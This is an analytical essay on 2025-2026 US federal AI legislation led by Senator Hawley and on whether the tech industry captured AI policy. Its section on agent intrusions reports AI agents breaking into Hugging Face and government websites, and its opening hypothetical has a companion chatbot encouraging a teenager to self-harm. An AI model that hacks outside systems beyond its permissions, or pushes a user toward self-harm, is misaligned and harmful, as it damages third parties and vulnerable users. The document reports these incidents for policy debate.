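Suppose a chatbot that has played a 15-year-old's devoted friend for months encourages her to hurt herself. Her parents can already sue in state court, but they may have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product, and the company may argue that its terms of service require private arbitration. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go forward in Garcia's case in May 2025, but that early ruling does not settle the law nationwide.

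The GUARD Act would prohibit the company from letting the girl use its product. If the company had not checked her age, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $250,000. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, but the bill treats each violation separately. If a court counted every underage user as a violation, 1,000 underage users could cost the company up to $250 million.

A criminal case would be harder because prosecutors would have to show that the company knew, or recklessly disregarded, that its chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to harm themselves. If managers had ignored complaints about similar conversations, that would be strong evidence. The original bill also covered a chatbot that "encourages" self-harm, but the revised version dropped that word. The company could therefore argue that encouragement alone was not enough.

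The GUARD Act would not give her parents a right to sue, although the attorney general could ask a court to order restitution. The AI LEAD Act would let them bring their own federal case. They might argue that a reasonable alternative design would have ended the conversation and directed her to a crisis line. If they claimed that the company gave no warning, it would struggle to argue that the danger was obvious, because the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. The terms of service could not waive the family's rights or force the dispute out of court.

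The outcome might have been different if she had used a general homework assistant, as Adam Raine first did. The GUARD Act's age check might not apply, because such an assistant isn't clearly a companion. But the act's definition of a companion includes a chatbot that responds to emotional disclosures in a way that simulates a relationship, and an assistant could start doing that after months of ordinary use. The AI LEAD Act would cover the assistant either way, but it would not require an age check. It could prevent the injury only if the prospect of a lawsuit had already persuaded the company to build a safer product.

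### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. AI companies later disclosed other intrusions, including some into government websites. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September, writing to Sam Altman that Americans deserved to know what had happened. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

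Hawley held a hearing on the intrusions on 30 September, this time in the disaster management subcommittee. He invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Altman's absence gave Hawley a reason to complain, but it also prevented senators from questioning him under oath.

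Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product, and that a company that builds one recklessly should pay if the agent crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. He also attacked AI companies for seeking an exemption from antitrust law while asking for regulation. "They want to write all the regulations," he said, as quoted in LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

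Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that hacking laws fit these cases badly because they often require proof of intent and Congress wrote them for human offenders. If an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own, prosecutors may find no person who intended it. Ohm thought existing law on negligence and unfair business practices could apply to some companies. He recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths.

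The other witnesses wanted rules that would apply before any damage occurred:

- Chris Painter, president of METR, a group that tests advanced models, wanted companies to disclose more about what their models can do and what has gone wrong.
- Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wanted outside researchers to have the same access as employees while a company develops a model.
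- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wanted to slow the companies' race to automate AI research itself.
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, described an attacker who had used an AI model against a water utility.

Hawley's Republican colleagues were less enthusiastic about new rules. Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, so the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about the technology but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Ashley Moody of Florida showed more interest in new rules than Scott or Ernst and asked about incident reporting. On China, Kokotajlo answered that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese progress at the frontier.

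The worry about China is a better argument against rules that delay a model's release than against liability. A company that must pay damages when its AI agents break into computer systems has a reason to secure those agents, but it doesn't need a regulator's permission to release them. The risk of large damages could still make it more cautious about releasing a powerful agent.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the start of October. It would amend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to cover both the people who run AI agents and the companies that develop them. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, describes a different test for each. Operators would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take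 reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to jail.

Developers of the most capable models already know that their systems can find and exploit software weaknesses, so most cases against them would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. Courts often apply that test in suits for damages, but it is an unusually broad basis for criminal punishment because a company could commit a crime through carelessness alone. Hawley argues that the threat of liability would make companies take product safety more seriously.

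### Testing advanced models

Blumenthal used the September 2026 hearing to promote another bill he had written with Hawley, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. These developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

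The department would test for dangers such as loss of human control, deception and use by foreign adversaries. No developer could release a covered model without taking part in the program, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

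The bill is less strict than its penalties suggest. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) requires a developer to participate and supply information, but the developer's model does not have to pass. Even if the department found serious dangers, the bill would not let it stop the release. The ban also covers only models made available to outsiders, so a company could keep using a dangerous model internally. The Senate draft that Cruz was negotiating with Klobuchar would give the government more power over releases.

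Critics think even this program would grow. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called it a de facto regulatory scheme, because the government would demand information under threat of fines, and noted that the bill provided no new money. Without enough staff, the department could work slowly, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. If officials treated participation as incomplete until the test was over, they could cause the delay that Scott and Ernst feared.

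Hawley and Blumenthal replied in a letter to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" after the recent intrusions, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They could add money and a deadline to reduce the risk of delay without weakening the test.

### Counting layoffs

In June 2026, Hawley took his argument about jobs to the Las Vegas convention of the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers. He said "AI cheerleaders" wanted to replace every job they could with an algorithm. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* reported that he called for workers to have rights over AI in the workplace and for a law to stop self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers. Supporters of self-driving vehicles say they would improve safety and relieve a shortage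 of drivers.

His main bill on AI and jobs, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, is far more modest. He introduced it in November 2025 with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. It would initially require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, and how many they had hired, substantially because of AI. The department would publish the results. According to the Workplace Privacy Report (2025), the department could later extend the requirement to some private companies, after considering their size and their effect on employment.

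The bill would not directly protect any worker. Under it, a company that dismissed a thousand people would only have to report the number within 30 days after the quarter ended. Existing federal law helps individual workers more, because it generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff.

The numbers might also be unreliable. Companies rarely cut jobs for one reason, and each would have to judge whether AI was a substantial cause. Executives might credit AI with cuts caused by falling sales to impress investors, or attribute cuts caused by AI to something else to avoid a political backlash.

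Still, Congress can't easily decide how much retraining or unemployment support to fund if it doesn't know where AI is eliminating jobs. In the case for the bill presented by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025), Hawley said that experts expected AI to push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Regular reports would help show whether that was happening, but Congress would have to take further action to protect workers.

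The Faster Labor Contracts Act, which Hawley also promoted to the Teamsters, might help some workers sooner. It would stop employers from dragging out negotiations over a new union's first contract, which the union could use to limit automation. The House passed the bill in June 2026.

Two smaller AI bills address data use and electricity prices. Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue companies that used their personal data or creative work without consent (Shein, 2025, *Hawley-Blumenthal Bill Lets Americans Sue AI Firms Over Data*). The GRID Act is meant to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills.

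### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of Hawley's AI bills had become law by early December 2026. The GUARD Act had gone furthest, winning Judiciary Committee approval 22–0 in April and reaching the Senate floor in May, where it was still waiting. Hawley blamed pressure from technology companies, but did not name them or describe what they had done. Competing legislation is another possible reason for the delay. The House had passed its own package on children's online safety, which several senators called "toothless", and in August a Senate committee advanced four different bills, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in mid-November some senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill.

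The other main bills had not left committee. The Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved the GUARD Act but still had the AI LEAD Act before it, which suggests that senators find it easier to restrict one product for children than to expose a whole industry to lawsuits. The layoffs bill was in the committee that handles health and labor, and the testing bill was in Cruz's Commerce Committee.

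All these bills will expire with the current Congress, and Hawley will lose his chairmanships when Democrats take control of the Senate. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new lead sponsor. But Blumenthal and Murphy will be in the majority, and Democratic chairmen may be more willing than Cruz was to hold votes on Hawley's proposals.

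## What the split shows about industry influence over federal AI policy

The failure of Hawley's AI bills is weak evidence that the technology industry controls federal policy. None of the bills has become law, which is consistent with industry control, but most bills in Congress die, including many that no industry opposes. Proving regulatory capture, a more specific charge, would take more evidence.

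### What capture means

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules mainly benefit the industry. In his best-known example, the federal board that regulated airlines had not allowed a new major carrier into the market since 1938. A company with millions of dollars at stake in a rule will pay for lobbyists, while a voter who loses a few dollars has little reason to learn about it.

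Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, thought scholars alleged regulatory capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they set a stricter standard. Policy must repeatedly serve the industry and depart from the public interest, and the industry must have deliberately caused that departure. Their book also covers "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens or removes rules instead of using them against competitors. Critics of Trump's AI policy mostly allege the corrosive kind.

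The hardest part of showing regulatory capture is establishing what serves the public interest. If the tech right is correct that light rules help the US economy grow and compete with China, those rules benefit the public as well as the companies, and there is no capture, however hard the companies lobbied.

Access and donations don't prove that an industry caused a policy, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them and officials have to consult the people who build the technology. The evidence is stronger if an official changes position after the industry asks, or if the industry gets something unexpected given the official's party and stated beliefs.

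### Sacks and the advisers

When Sacks joined the government, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he kept, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'*. His public filings did not give the value of those stakes, so outsiders could not calculate whether he gained or lost by serving.

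Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances without a waiver, and the White House gave Sacks waivers. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), the ethics scholar Kathleen Clark called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments at substantial cost to himself. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts in his firm's holdings. His lawyers added that Congress created his type of appointment to bring in private experts.

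His reply is a good answer to the charge of illegality. Neither his reply nor the size of his portfolio settles whether his investments affected his advice, since an investor who sincerely believed in light regulation would have recommended it with or without the shares. Bannon made a similar distinction when he told NPR, "My bigger problem is his judgment."

The history of the December 2025 order is better evidence of influence. The administration shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it, but Trump signed the order after OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. That sequence fits the causal part of the definition, although Trump had also seen Congress fail twice to pass preemption.

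Federal AI policy did not become noticeably stricter after Sacks left his post as AI czar in March 2026, so he was probably not the only reason it was lenient. But he still has an advisory role as co-chair of the science and technology council, and he said the new post let him advise on a wider range of technologies, according to DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*. *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026) reports that the council's members come almost entirely from the executive ranks of technology companies, while Biden's council was mostly academic.

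Bannon also feared that Sacks and his friends would seek a taxpayer rescue if AI investments collapsed. Sacks had campaigned for government help when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. He wrote in November 2025 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", then warned weeks later that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. A bailout would be easier to call capture than light regulation, because taxpayers would directly cover investors' losses.

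### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying totals are a limited measure of industry influence over federal AI policy. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI less than $2 million. These totals include work on taxes, antitrust and immigration, and companies don't have to report how much they spent on AI. The totals also omit a chief executive's conversations at a White House dinner.

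Campaign money is easier to trace. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with $100 million and a position on regulation close to Sacks's. Meta planned its own super PACs, and news reports put the combined pledges at up to $200 million. Andreessen and Horowitz later gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Its main rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards.

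Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily on friendly candidates of both parties in 2024. Congress then passed a law the crypto industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

At first the AI network seemed to be repeating that success. By early July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries and two had not yet had theirs, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). The only loser was Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat, so every Republican it had backed in a completed primary had won. But Public First had also lost only one race. Two networks with opposing aims can both have excellent records if they mostly back favorites. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, which also mostly backs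 favorites, won all 74 of its 2026 races in which its candidate was favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The networks did worse in the general election. Leading the Future's biggest bet in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Republicans did badly almost everywhere that night, so these defeats may have had little to do with AI money. But the networks had already become cautious. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

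The networks' most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The industry's donors defeated a critic but did not gain an ally, because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

The money could still have worked as a threat, since a member of Congress who drops a bill for fear of an $8 million advertising campaign leaves no record of it. In *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026), Democratic strategists said big money was one reason their party had been slow to confront the industry.

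### Who won each dispute

| Dispute | What the tech right wanted | What the populists wanted | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | A ten-year halt to enforcement of state AI laws | State laws left in force | Populists, by a Senate vote of 99–1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Preemption in a must-pass bill | Preemption left out | Populists, without a floor vote |
| December 2025 order | Federal pressure on states | No order | Tech right, but most state laws survive |
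| Chip exports to China | More sales | Tighter limits | Tech right, by presidential decision |
| Safety commitments, September 2026 | Voluntary standards | Binding rules and liability | Tech right, by presidential decision |
| Hawley's bills | Few new federal duties | New duties and lawsuits | Tech right so far, because Congress has not acted |

The record only partly supports the view that the industry loses open votes but wins through executive action and congressional inaction. The full Senate settled only one of these disputes, the moratorium, by a direct vote. Inaction blocks Hawley's bills, but it also leaves state AI laws in place. When leaders left preemption out of the defense bill, they also left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia had lobbied against the act.

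The industry did best on questions that Trump could decide alone. His administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July, days after Jensen Huang met Trump. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. His executive order on state AI laws that month was a smaller success because it left those laws in force.

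The table leaves out decisions that never became public disputes, though industry influence may matter most in those. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on subjects voters ignore and loses that advantage when they start paying attention. The moratorium fits his theory well, since it passed the House almost unnoticed and failed in the Senate once its opponents publicized it.

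### Other explanations

Trump's dismissal of existential fears about AI in mid-September 2026 suggests that he may simply believe in light regulation. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits of those controls, and board committees to review the results.

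Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it created no legal penalty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. The text left open the possibility of making the steps law. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the next day that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

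Some of the companies had publicly asked for more than this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and said at the White House that the technology had "very real risks". OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted federal legislation that raised safety standards. If those requests were sincere, Trump opposed regulation more than part of the industry did, which does not fit easily with a simple account of industry capture.

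Even without encouragement from donors, many Republicans dislike regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred voluntary standards, and Thune thought Congress would eventually need at least "light touch" rules, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Their views are enough to explain why Hawley's bills stalled. They explain the campaign against state laws less well, because Republicans have long supported states' rights and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium.

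Belief in a race with China explains the opposition to rules that might slow American companies. But the same belief would ordinarily lead a president to keep the best chips away from Chinese developers, and Trump allowed more chip sales to them. Sacks argues that Chinese companies that buy American chips will stay dependent on American technology instead of helping Huawei improve its own. That is a serious argument, though many China hawks reject it. Trump may also have wanted the revenue.

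Chip exports are therefore the best evidence for the charge that industry has captured federal AI policy. Nvidia asked for the change, stood to gain a great deal from it, and got it from a president whose stated concern about China was a reason to refuse. The December order is the next best evidence. Trump's own opinions and ordinary Republican politics explain the result on the voluntary commitments about as well as industry pressure does.

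These explanations can also overlap. In Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's outlook from people they admire and spend time with. Trump has spent a lot of time with technology executives. Cultural capture would be hard to distinguish from honest persuasion, though, and a definition that counts every successful argument by an executive as capture is too broad to be useful.

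### Policy and public opinion

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, published in March 2026, called the December order "blatant industry capture". It cited a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy.

Polling in 2026 showed similar discontent. In a Navigator Research survey of electoral battlegrounds, 86% said it was important for the next Congress to adopt stricter safety standards for large technology companies, according to Winsor. In the same survey, 65% agreed that AI executives belonged to "a corrupt elite". Navigator is a progressive polling project, and the statement about executives also included claims that they sold addictive products and manipulated politics, so it probably attracted people who disliked any of those things. Still, wording alone cannot explain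 such high support for stricter standards.

Federal policy is looser than most voters say they want. That supports the claim that it departs from the public interest, but majorities can be wrong about technical questions, and a poll question about "stricter standards" can't show whether voters would choose Hawley's liability bill or Cruz's rules on catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of technology, social media and AI, and voters who see no difference between the parties can't easily punish one of them for its AI policy.

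### The charge against safety advocates

Sacks makes the opposite accusation. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt startups. This is closer to Stigler's original theory, in which established companies use rules to keep competitors out. Some of Trump's populist supporters agree. In *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized*, a post on a right-wing blog, Sundance (2026) accused Amodei, Musk and Barack Obama of seeking capture, without offering evidence. Hawley similarly suspects that the companies want to write the rules themselves.

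The accusation should meet the same standard. Anthropic certainly tries to influence policy. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, on the condition that the money go toward educating the public rather than elections, and Amodei gave $1 million to the network's election effort. Anthropic could also afford audits that would strain a small competitor. But the main federal proposals impose their heaviest duties on very large developers. For instance, the revenue threshold in Obernolte and Trahan's draft would exempt almost every startup but cover Anthropic.

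Anthropic has also not obtained the federal rules it wants, so at most it has attempted regulatory capture. CNBC reported that New York Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the reporting rules and penalties in the state's AI bill before signing it, and that Leading the Future then supported the law. Because Anthropic's main political opponents could accept the law, it is not an obvious barrier to competition.

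Some people also suspect that wealthy safety donors are behind the populist campaign, and there are connections between the two. The Future of Life Institute had Bannon speak at its September conference. Brad Carson runs both ARI and Public First Action, which paid for advertisements in early 2026 supporting Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June and does not disclose its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of its support for populists comes from people in the AI industry.

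The timing makes it unlikely that this money created the movement. Public First did not exist when the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, although ARI had campaigned against it. Hawley was attacking social media companies years earlier. Some Republicans were still angry that technology executives had removed Trump from their platforms, according to a news article excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*. The donors and the populists also want different things. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive federal rules, while Bannon's colleague Joe Allen wants state laws to slow the companies down.

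### The November 2026 midterms

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. Reuters' *'Trump has cost us'* (2026) called it the party's worst defeat in decades and attributed it to fuel prices, the Iran war and corruption in Washington. Trump said it was "largely true" that the war had hurt Republicans by raising gasoline prices.

Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, instead interpreted the result as a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview. The best support for that view is that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Unlike a Senate race, a ballot measure isolates one question. But people who vote against a data center may be worried about their electricity bills and have no opinion about preemption or chatbots.

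At a Reuters conference in New York on 1 December, Bannon called the result a repudiation of some of the policies of the president and "particularly his advisers". He said Trump had delivered on tariffs and the economy but not on ending foreign wars, carrying out mass deportations or dealing with H-1B visas, according to Palmer (2026), in *MAGA Architect Reveals Messy Stephen Miller Prediction*. Bannon had earlier warned that AI would cost Republicans votes in 2026, but the only item he listed that directly concerned the tech right was his old complaint about visas.

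Bannon expected the White House to return to "hardcore MAGA policies" under Stephen Miller, whom Trump had just promoted to chief of staff. Miller is best known for restricting immigration. The populist revival Bannon predicted could therefore make it harder for technology companies to hire foreign engineers without setting any new requirements for the AI systems those engineers build.
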